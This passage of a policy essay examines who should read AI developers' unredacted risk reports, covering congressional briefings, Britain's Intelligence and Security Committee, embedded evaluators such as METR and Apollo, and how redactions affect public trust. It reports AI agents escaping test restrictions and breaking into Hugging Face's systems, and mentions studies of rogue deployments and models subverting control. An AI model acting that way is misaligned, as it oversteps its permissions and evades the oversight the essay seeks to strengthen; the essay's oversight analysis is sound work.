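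Legislators can also hear directly from developers. Claims Journal reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, planned to brief officials and lawmakers in July on the company's next models, including their effects on work. Such meetings are useful and faster than a subpoena, but the company chooses the topics, and a legislator who hears only from the company cannot check what it leaves out.

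### All members, a committee or a few leaders?

The executive branch can share secret information with every member of Congress, with a committee, or with only the "Gang of Eight". This group consists of the party leaders in both chambers and the senior member of each party on the two intelligence committees. The law allows Gang of Eight briefings for covert action abroad, and presidents have also used them for other sensitive matters.

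The table applies the earlier leak model, again with an invented 1% chance of a leak for each independent reader.

| Readers | Number | Chance of any leak |
|---|---|---|
| Gang of Eight | 8 | 8% |
| Senate Intelligence Committee | 17 | 16% |
| The same committee with ten cleared staff | 27 | 24% |
| All senators | 100 | 63% |
| All voting members of Congress | 535 | Over 99% |

The Gang of Eight has a serious weakness despite these figures, because its members may have to assess technical material without expert help. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, learned of a secret surveillance programme under rules that kept him from consulting his staff or lawyers. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not fully evaluate the programme, but the administration could still say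 that it had informed Congress.

Most legislators reading an AI risk report would be in Rockefeller's position. The ten staff in the table add 8 percentage points to the chance of a leak, about as much as the Gang of Eight, but they are probably the only readers on the list who would notice a badly designed test. A committee with specialist staff is therefore a much better audience for the full version than a few leaders without such staff.

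All members should still learn the conclusions, because they all vote on the resulting laws and budgets. A briefing for the whole Senate can cover how severe a danger is, how confident the testers are and what the government plans to do. A leak from that briefing might embarrass the administration or the developer, but it would do much less damage than a leak of the full text.

Choosing the committee is hard because Executive Order 14409 gives tasks to the Treasury, the NSA, CISA and others, which answer to different committees. The intelligence committees know the NSA well, while the Senate Commerce Committee oversees the parent institute of the testing centre. If each committee sees only its own agency's part, none can tell whether the parts fit together. Congress could avoid this by forming a small joint group from the relevant committees, with a shared staff and the right to read everything.

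### Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee

The UK already has something like this for its main intelligence agencies, MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. The Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members, drawn from both Houses of Parliament and several parties. The prime minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, and each House then appoints its own members. Ministers can't serve. The members don't go through ordinary vetting, but the Official Secrets Act binds them for life, and they read classified material from the agencies.

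Before the committee reports to Parliament, the prime minister can remove material that would harm the agencies' work. The committee marks each cut in the published text with asterisks, so readers can see where something is missing. This is better than METR's practice of flagging only the removals it considers important, and it would be easy to adopt for AI risk disclosures.

A body modelled on Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee could easily copy its weaknesses too. Ministers can withhold some sensitive information from the committee, and the prime minister can delay its reports. The committee sent Boris Johnson its report on Russian interference in October 2019, but Parliament did not receive it until July 2020, after a general election. In 2025 its chair complained that the Cabinet Office, part of the government the committee oversees, controlled the committee's staff and resources.

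The UK AI Security Institute is part of the science department, which the committee has not traditionally overseen. The committee's remit can be expanded by agreement with the prime minister, so it could be allowed to read the institute's classified findings without a new law. The committee would need technical staff and some assurance that a warning would not take nine months to be published.

In both countries, clearance to read state secrets would not give a committee many of the documents that matter, because most of a developer's risk report is unclassified and belongs to the company. An NDA would offer only weak protection in Congress, because a member could not be sued for reading a trade secret aloud in the chamber. A developer could reasonably insist that legislators' specialist staff read the report in a secure room and take away only their notes on the risks. If the developer refused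 even that, a committee would have good grounds for a subpoena.

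## Should academic and nonprofit researchers see it?

Researchers at American universities and nonprofits can't threaten a developer with a subpoena, as a congressional committee can, so the developer usually decides whether they see more than the public version. Developers have shown more to a few specialist groups, and in September 2026 two chief executives promised to give outsiders much deeper access. The groups that have received it so far include hardly any universities.

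### Who has had access so far

Until recently, developers mostly gave outside researchers models to test. OpenAI, for example, has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4.

METR's pilot in February and March 2026 went further. Four developers took part: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They let METR test the strongest models they had in-house and read the models' raw chains of thought (the unedited reasoning a model writes before it answers). Each company also shared nonpublic information about what these models could do, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its models were improving. Some of this information came from a detailed questionnaire that METR designed, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a separate paper from the one on internal deployments.

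METR studied whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it very robust.

METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company then decided which nonpublic information could appear in the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report itself, though METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy. Some of METR's earlier agreements had required a company's approval before publication, so this arrangement gave it more independence.

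However, a company could leave the pilot silently until it approved the use of its information, so the public can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. If eight companies joined such a pilot and two had a serious problem, but one of those two left after reading its private report, the public report would show a serious problem at one company in seven rather than the true figure of one in four.

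In March 2026 a METR employee also spent three weeks inside Anthropic, testing some of the systems that monitor its AI agents. An Anthropic employee had proposed this separately from the pilot. Charnock and colleagues call it the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get employee-like access to systems, staff and documents. Anthropic fixed at least one problem within a day of METR finding it.

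The next embedded assessment followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's models escaped the restrictions on an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling possibly misaligned AI systems, went to OpenAI to investigate how the agents had behaved. They planned to spend two days there but spent six, because OpenAI agreed to extra visits to clear up questions about the evidence.

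The investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they delegated a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. The findings are therefore better evidence about the records OpenAI provided than about anything missing from them.

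In October, METR and Redwood each sent one employee to OpenAI for three weeks to test its internal monitoring, according to METR's list of its work.

### How an embedded assessment should work

Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have the same access as employees who do similar work, such as the developer's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. Evaluators could test the relevant systems, read incident reports and agents' logs, interview staff and follow internal messaging channels. This would let them compare written policies with what people do. The developer would normally grant requests for more information and explain any refusal to the evaluator.

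In return, the developer could vet the evaluators, give them company laptops, log what they open and check their notes before they leave the building. Evaluators might also have to wait a set period before joining one of the developer's competitors. Similarly, certain senior US bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from an institution they supervised.

The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every three months and keep editorial control over it. The developer could redact narrowly defined sensitive information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. The evaluators would say whether any redaction affected their conclusions. The developer would then publish a plan for carrying out the recommendations it accepted and its reasons for rejecting any others.

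Evaluators would report serious findings to a named senior employee responsible for safety. If that person responded inadequately, the evaluators could go to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Charnock and colleagues also want a route to a government body for the worst unresolved cases, but they treat it as an extension of the basic design because developers may not accept it voluntarily. Including it from the start would be better, since the board may have approved the decision that worries the evaluators.

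Charnock and colleagues think these assessments should be continuous, because a developer can change its models and monitoring soon after a short review ends. They point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant. But those inspectors work for a regulator and the plant's owner can't remove them, whereas an AI developer can end a nonprofit evaluator's access.

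Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it happened much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it hopes to do embedded evaluations itself. But the argument is sound for any danger that appears while a company is using a model only internally.

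### What the chief executives promised

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He promised that a team would have ongoing access, desks in Anthropic's offices, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's internal risk assessors. Under his proposal, Anthropic could redact material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. "Commercially sensitive" is a broad category, so how much Anthropic could redact depends heavily on who interprets it.

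OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed on 12 September by promising "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support but made no commitment.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the promises but warned that the assessments might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave their findings little weight. This became a practical concern on 16 November, when OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

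Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce staff will review some of the tests OpenAI uses to detect behaviour such as deception. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security problems, confidentiality problems or conflicts of interest. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

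Apollo Research is sending six people to investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' control. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule prevents Apollo from publishing office rumours, but it also lets OpenAI obstruct an accurate account that no document supports. Apollo can still report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, though.

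| | Charnock and colleagues' design | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Continuous | Six weeks | Four months |
| Access | Equal to that of comparable employees | A handful of models, selected tests and records; OpenAI decides on further requests | Limited to an agreed scope |
| What the developer may redact | Narrowly defined sensitive information | Intellectual property and other nonpublic information | Confidential information, including evidence, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable |
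| What evaluators may say about their limits | The main limitations, and whether redactions affect the conclusions | Which requests OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected the conclusions | The conditions of the work, and how redactions affect the conclusions |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported criticism of these terms. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators before the company fired him, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such assessments and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.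 Korbak may hold a grudge, but Transluce's own description of its access supports his main point.

By early December, Apollo was complaining too that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training", in the words of its head of research, Alex Meinke, as Faisal reported in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

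The full agreement would probably show who is right. OpenAI's November announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, offered Apollo multiple selected models, both public and unreleased, for the first stage alone. If Meinke described the restriction accurately, Apollo has good reason to object. The dispute also shows why evaluators should insist on the right to describe their conditions. If Apollo had lacked that right, the public might have assumed for four months that it was seeing everything it needed.

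### Dependence on the companies

METR has been unusually frank about how much it needs developers' goodwill. It wrote that its work relies on "strong working relationships" with companies, and that this influenced the design of its pilot, including the silent exit. These relationships also affected smaller decisions, such as how readily METR challenged redactions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

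Leaving out weak claims is normal good practice. Avoiding comparisons is a greater loss, because a regulator would want to know which company has the worst monitoring. METR stands by its conclusions, and the pilot's main finding was unflattering to the participants. But readers should expect METR's reports to be more accurate than complete.

Most rules about independence concern money, and the specialist nonprofits do fairly well by that standard. METR raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, about seven times the annual budget of the US government's testing centre. Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI will cover the computing costs.

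Evaluators also depend on companies for access. One reader commented under METR's report that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." An evaluator that specialises in confidential reviews can't do them if the companies stop inviting it. Several developers have also given METR free use of their models, which it needs for its research and engineering.

Outside evaluators probably have little bargaining power in an ordinary month, but they have more after an incident. OpenAI needed a credible outsider to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and few organisations could have done it. If a developer dropped METR after a harsh report, journalists and legislators would notice. Because there are few evaluators, they have some bargaining power, which they could use together by refusing any contract that allows an evaluation to end without a public explanation.

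Legislation could make outside review less dependent on companies' goodwill. Charnock and colleagues point to Illinois' SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. These developers can't avoid review altogether, but they can still look for a lenient auditor.

### The same few names

In the Future of Life Institute's survey of AI companies (2025), OpenAI named METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs as examples of independent labs that tested its models. Two of them were on OpenAI's list of embedded assessors in 2026. METR has also run the four-company pilot and taken part in all three placements described above. Anthropic gave METR the full version of its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic also planned to have its security incidents of July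 2026 reviewed by METR.

Few organisations have both the necessary technical skill and good security, so this concentration is understandable. Charnock and colleagues expect embedded assessments to strain these organisations further, because they may have to take staff away from research and from testing new models. They hope that more evaluators will eventually emerge to meet demand.

Relying on one organisation also means a single failure could affect oversight of several companies. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they did not reach any sensitive information. But a serious breach could have made every developer reluctant to share its full reports with any nonprofit.

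The main audience for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked much like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may still improve OpenAI's safety, but the public shouldn't count a company in that position as an independent check.

### Trade secrets and legal trouble

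Developers reasonably fear that embedded evaluators will learn more than they need to. Evaluators may overhear a conversation about an unrelated project or pick up an engineer's way of solving a problem, and redaction cannot remove what they have learned. Charnock and colleagues reply that a developer can seat evaluators away from unrelated work and log their activity. They add that strict cooling-off periods could make evaluators less of a risk in some respects than employees, who may be free to join a competitor immediately.

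This is a good answer for an evaluator who works with one company, but a weaker one for an organisation like METR, which received confidential information from four competitors in the same month. An evaluator could reveal one company's methods to another just by asking a well-informed question. Using a separate team for each company would reduce that danger but require more qualified people, who are already scarce.

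If evaluators read the full version on the developer's machines, as researchers read census data in secure rooms, the nonprofit holds no copy for an attacker to steal. Charnock and colleagues note that this kind of training data is commercially sensitive mainly in bulk, so a developer can also let evaluators inspect a random sample.

Legal exposure is harder to avoid. In 2020 a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could do the same with an evaluator's findings. While embedded assessments remain voluntary, a developer can avoid this risk by refusing scrutiny. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators warn the developer of any legal demand and ask the court to keep the material confidential. They think developers will largely have to accept the remaining risk, because an assessment that could never embarrass anyone would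 provide no assurance.

An exit clause, one of the protections they discuss, would go too far. It could let a developer block the findings, though the evaluator would still have to disclose that the assessment took place. This is better than METR's silent exit, because readers would know that something was missing. But a developer would be most tempted to use the clause when the findings were worst, so the clause is tolerable only in a first pilot.

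### Why university researchers might refuse

Scientists' careers depend on publishing work that others can check. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation department, ISED, recommends that evaluators disclose enough for others to judge an evaluation's quality and, where feasible, replicate it. But under Transluce's terms, a professor who spent six weeks on an internal-only OpenAI model could not publish any results about it.

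Many American universities refuse contracts that let an outside party veto publication. They do so partly on principle and partly because restricted research can lose the export-control exemption that complicated the bird flu case. The cooling-off period is another obstacle, especially for doctoral students. Those who hope to work at an AI company might have to rule out several of their most likely employers just as they start looking for a job.

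A delay in publication is much easier to accept than a veto. In September OpenAI published principles for outside assessors that include time to fix findings before publication (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, 2026). Security researchers already work under embargoes like this. But the contract should set a final date, or the developer could postpone publication by making repairs slowly.

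Academics also do some confidential work without expecting a paper from it, such as reviewing unpublished manuscripts for journals and grant applications for governments. A statistician could spend a week checking the analysis in a risk report and then sign a short public statement on whether it supports the report's conclusion. That would be a reasonable request of a tenured professor but a poor use of a student's time.

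### What specialist nonprofits may miss

The groups that developers have given access are strongest at testing AI agents and looking for signs of misalignment. Assessing a full risk report may also require knowledge of virology, network security and how organisations behave under pressure. For example, an expert on industrial accidents might notice that staff have learned to ignore alarms, which an excellent machine learning researcher could easily overlook.

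Reviewers with similar backgrounds also tend to make similar mistakes. Suppose a report contains an error that any one team has a 40% chance of missing. If three teams' mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three miss it is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6%. If the teams use the same methods and always miss the same errors, the chance stays at 40%, however many teams the developer invites. The true figure for the current evaluators must be between these two, and adding people with different training would lower it.

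The best argument for admitting critics, including those who think the whole field exaggerates the danger, is that they are more likely to question assumptions that METR and Apollo share with the developer, for example that a test for scheming really measures scheming. However, a sceptic may read carelessly because they expect to find nothing.

However, admitting every critic would be a mistake. Von Arx could criticize OpenAI's terms freely because she was not one of its assessors, whereas METR's staff have to be much more guarded. Some of the best experts should therefore stay outside the restricted tier and examine the public version and the terms of each assessment.

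### How to widen the pool

The quickest way to bring in university scientists is to attach them to organisations that developers already trust. METR could take on a virologist for the biology chapter and provide the security that a professor working alone can't. Charnock and colleagues also recommend involving several organisations when one lacks the expertise. The nonprofit would still choose its own critics, so it should advertise the places openly.

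Standard contracts would help smaller institutions. Charnock and colleagues suggest templates mainly to save time, but a template could also set the publication terms in advance: a fixed delay, no veto, and a right to state the overall conclusion. A university's lawyers could approve the template once instead of negotiating with each developer. Independent funders could pay for someone to cover a scientist's teaching, so that the developer doesn't have to.

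Researchers who aren't invited to read full risk reports would benefit from stronger "safe harbors", which are promises not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for testing a model in good faith. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy describes an October 2024 workshop at which many speakers wanted these stronger protections for outside evaluators. Safe harbors would not give anyone access to a full report, but they would let more people find risks in public models and build the record of careful work that a developer could reasonably ask for before granting access.

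Developers will also want to reject some candidates, as OpenAI can with Transluce's staff. Security and conflicts of interest are fair grounds, but a company could use either as an excuse to exclude a persistent critic. The company should therefore give the evaluator a written reason for each rejection, and the evaluator should publish how many people were rejected and the general grounds for rejection.

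## What does an outside reader's access do for the public version?

Most people will never read the full version of a risk report. An outside reader with access to it can still help them, either by getting the developer to improve the public version or by telling them how much to trust it. Anthropic's risk reports are a good test of both, because METR read the full text of several and then wrote about them publicly.

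### METR's first reviews

For the pilot sabotage report of 2025, METR received Anthropic's draft with and without the redactions. It also used an "assurance checklist" to ask Anthropic to confirm the assumptions that METR's assessment would depend on. METR published the questions but not the answers. Its follow-up questions included how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitoring and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

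Anthropic asked METR to comment on the scope of the redactions, the public reasons for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether any redaction affected METR's disagreements with the report. METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every cut where it occurred. Readers who see only the public version can't check this themselves, and METR's confirmation assures them that nothing is missing from the unmarked passages.

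METR's comments improved the report too. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the final one listed 9 and 3, partly because Anthropic had addressed some of them. METR also recommended that Anthropic summarise what it had cut about the differences between its models. The published report then mentioned that METR had received an estimate of the increase in training compute, though it didn't include the figure.

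METR (2026) published reviews of two versions of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, from 11 February and 3 March, with an appendix on how the reviews differed. Outsiders can therefore see how METR's opinion changed as Anthropic revised the text.

METR was more critical in May 2026, when it reviewed the automated research and development (R&D) section of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had concluded that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating R&D in any field was very low, but METR found that the section did not adequately support this. Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used the model, but METR thought the sample too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In addition, it had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating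 it.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field. The public therefore learned that the conclusion was probably right but the argument for it was weak. This matters because Anthropic might want to use the same argument for a stronger model.

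The section contained no redactions for METR to comment on, but METR noted in an updated review that it relied substantially on nonpublic evidence, including the survey, internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out. A lack of redactions is poor evidence of openness, because a developer can keep sensitive material out of a report from the start.

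### The August report in two versions

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web. One question in it was whether AI had doubled the pace of the company's research, which is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause.

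Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared the public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

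METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement was accurate on that indicator, and the company had some reason to think the true figure was lower. But someone who read only the public version might have imagined a speed-up of 1.5, and could not have learned that one indicator was within 0.03 of the threshold. A complete list of redactions would not have helped, because the problem was in the wording that remained, and only someone with both versions could notice it.

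METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

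The public waited twelve weeks for METR's correction, which is a long time if AI progress has doubled in speed. In 2025 METR read drafts, so Anthropic could act on its comments before publication. An outside reader should be able to read drafts every time, especially to compare the wording of the full and public versions.

### The November assessment

METR saw the private version during a larger investigation, which it also published on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the investigation's design. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and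 the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. According to Brinsa, METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

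The estimate depends heavily on the method. Other choices of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said the 1.4 might have arisen because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR judged overall that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. That guess matters a lot because Anthropic's threshold depends on the cause of the acceleration as well as its size.

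Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and say whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR reported that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its highest-level conclusions about risk, though METR could share the conclusions freely. A table in the assessment lists what METR could and could not discuss. The redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

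Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. That is a believable reason to hide an estimate of how fast its algorithms are improving. But three weeks earlier, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had promised that evaluators would share "evidence and reasoned conclusions", and the public got the conclusions without much of the best evidence.

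Liam Byrne, the British MP who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, requested the unredacted assessment on 27 November. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, cited commercial sensitivity and accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

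Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter with the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He rightly argued that a reason not to publish material is not necessarily a reason to withhold it from a committee. But British MPs, like members of Congress, can't be sued for what they say in the chamber, so a secure reading room for the committee's technical adviser would be safer than a copy.

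### A review by a Claude model

The August report also has a short section in which a Claude model reviews Anthropic's assessment of misalignment risk. The Next Web reported that, in this review, the model objected to the complete removal of one highly informative incident. Without this objection, the public might never have learned how much the incident mattered.

A Claude model is not an independent reviewer, because Anthropic trained it and controls what it reads. A developer could also run such a review ten times and publish the mildest result. Praise from the model should therefore count for very little. Criticism deserves more weight, because Anthropic published it when it could have left it out. But a developer that wanted to look candid could publish one complaint with little harm to itself.

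One advantage of the method is that an AI reviewer run on the developer's own systems adds nobody who might leak. Anthropic could make the results more credible by letting METR write the instructions and by promising to publish the first answer in full, apart from hazardous details.

### No outside reader: is silence suspicious?

What the public can infer from a redaction depends on whether an outsider has read the missing text and what that outsider is allowed to say about it.

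If a developer concludes that a model's risk is low but withholds some evidence that no outsider has seen, people may reasonably suspect that the evidence is bad. Economists call the formal version of this argument unravelling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed it in 1981. Suppose ten developers have evidence ranging from very reassuring to alarming, and publishing costs nothing. The developer with the most reassuring evidence publishes it to distinguish itself from the other nine. The average among the silent developers is now worse, so the one with the next most reassuring evidence has a reason to publish too. This continues until only the developer with the worst evidence is silent, and people can infer from its silence that its evidence is the worst.

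The argument fails if developers also have innocent reasons to withhold evidence. A developer with excellent results may still hide them because they include a pathogen recipe or a valuable training method. Suppose that, before seeing the redaction, the public thinks there is a 20% chance that the evidence undermines the developer's conclusion. Developers always hide such evidence. When the evidence supports the conclusion, they hide it for innocent reasons with probability q. By Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in light of new information, the chance that hidden evidence undermines the conclusion is:

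0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8q)

| Chance that a developer hides supportive evidence (q) | Chance that hidden evidence undermines the conclusion |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 71% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 20% |

The figures are invented, but they illustrate why some redactions are more suspicious than others. Almost any developer would hide its training compute from competitors, so q is close to 100% and the redaction reveals hardly anything. A company is less likely to have an innocent reason for removing every trace of an incident it could have described in general terms, so the missing incident in the August report is more worrying than the missing compute estimate in the pilot report.

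The published text can also indicate how a developer uses its discretion. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, was reassured by the August report partly because Anthropic disclosed a lot of alarming information that it did not have to. This is reasonable evidence of candour, though a company could admit to several small failures while hiding a large one.

### A reader who may only endorse

Now suppose an evaluator reads everything but may publish only if it agrees with the developer. Assume that it endorses 90% of sound conclusions and, by mistake, 20% of unsound ones. If the public starts out 80% confident in the conclusion, an endorsement should raise its confidence to about 95%:

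(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.95

This result is less reassuring than it looks, because the public hears nothing if the evaluator refuses to endorse the conclusion, and so can't tell a refusal from a case where the developer never invited anyone. The developer could also consult three evaluators in secret and publish any endorsement it gets. If their mistakes are independent, an unsound conclusion has a 49% chance of getting at least one endorsement. A published endorsement should then raise the public's confidence only to 89%, because the risk that an endorsed conclusion is wrong roughly doubles, from about 5% to 11%.

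A developer with a veto can produce the same effect. In October METR's staff reviewed the August report's section on misalignment on terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed these terms and said that Anthropic had made no redactions and that they had not changed any conclusions during its check. Their statement is reassuring about this review, but it can't show how often developers veto reviews, because the public would not have seen it if Anthropic had used its veto.

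### A reader who may say whether redactions matter

An evaluator who can publish freely about the effect of redactions is more useful. There are three main things it might report:

- The redactions don't affect the conclusions. The public can then judge the argument from the published evidence, and has to trust the evaluator only about the missing part. METR reported this about its four-company study, apart from exceptions that it noted in the text.
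- The redactions matter, but the evaluator agrees with the developer. The public learns that the published evidence is not the whole basis for the conclusion.
- The redactions matter, and the evaluator disagrees. The public does not learn exactly what is wrong, but a regulator or legislator knows to ask for the missing material.

Silence is also more informative if the public knows that the evaluator had the right to speak.

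In November, METR reported that the missing material mattered to its own conclusion as well as to Anthropic's. The public can infer that METR still estimated a rate of about twice the old one after seeing the hidden evidence, but not that this evidence points to a higher figure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took METR to be implying that there was a stronger case than the one it could publish. That is partly right, because METR found the hidden evidence more informative. But METR also wrote that much of it had multiple plausible interpretations, so it isn't necessarily more alarming.

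Mowshowitz accepted the redactions in exchange for getting the report, but suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the full version. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted report. She concluded from the public version and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. The public version was therefore useful even to someone without the best evidence.

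### Which rights make a report more credible?

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outside scientists generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgement on hard scientific questions. The scientists should be able to read the evidence and form their own views. Requiring evaluators to publish their evidence and methods also makes it easier to spot incompetent or overly friendly ones.

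This distinction is useful for sorting an outside reader's rights. METR's figure of 1.97 for Anthropic's indicator could be wrong if METR lied or miscalculated. Its guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration could be wrong even if METR was honest and careful, because reasonable experts might interpret the hidden evidence differently.

| Right of the outside reader | Example from METR's work | What the public still takes on trust |
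|---|---|---|
| Confirm that every cut is marked | Pilot sabotage report | That METR compared the versions carefully |
| Compare the wording of the two versions | "Not yet by a factor of 2" and 1.97 | That METR reported the private version accurately |
| Report what the developer refused or cancelled | The cancelled check on compute, described below | That METR's account is complete |
| Say whether the redactions matter | Pilot report and November assessment | METR's judgement of which evidence matters |
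| Give a conclusion based on hidden evidence | AI's share of the acceleration | METR's interpretation of the evidence |

The rights in the first three rows add the most credibility because they let METR report fairly simple facts that Anthropic could publicly dispute if they were wrong. For example, METR disclosed that, midway through the investigation, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on the question. The disclosure lets journalists and legislators ask why Anthropic dropped the check, though it doesn't reveal how the company divides its computing power.

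An outside evaluator's right to say whether redactions matter is also valuable, but it is most reassuring when the evaluator says they don't. If they do matter, the public knows that it is relying on the evaluator's word. METR acknowledged that people had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

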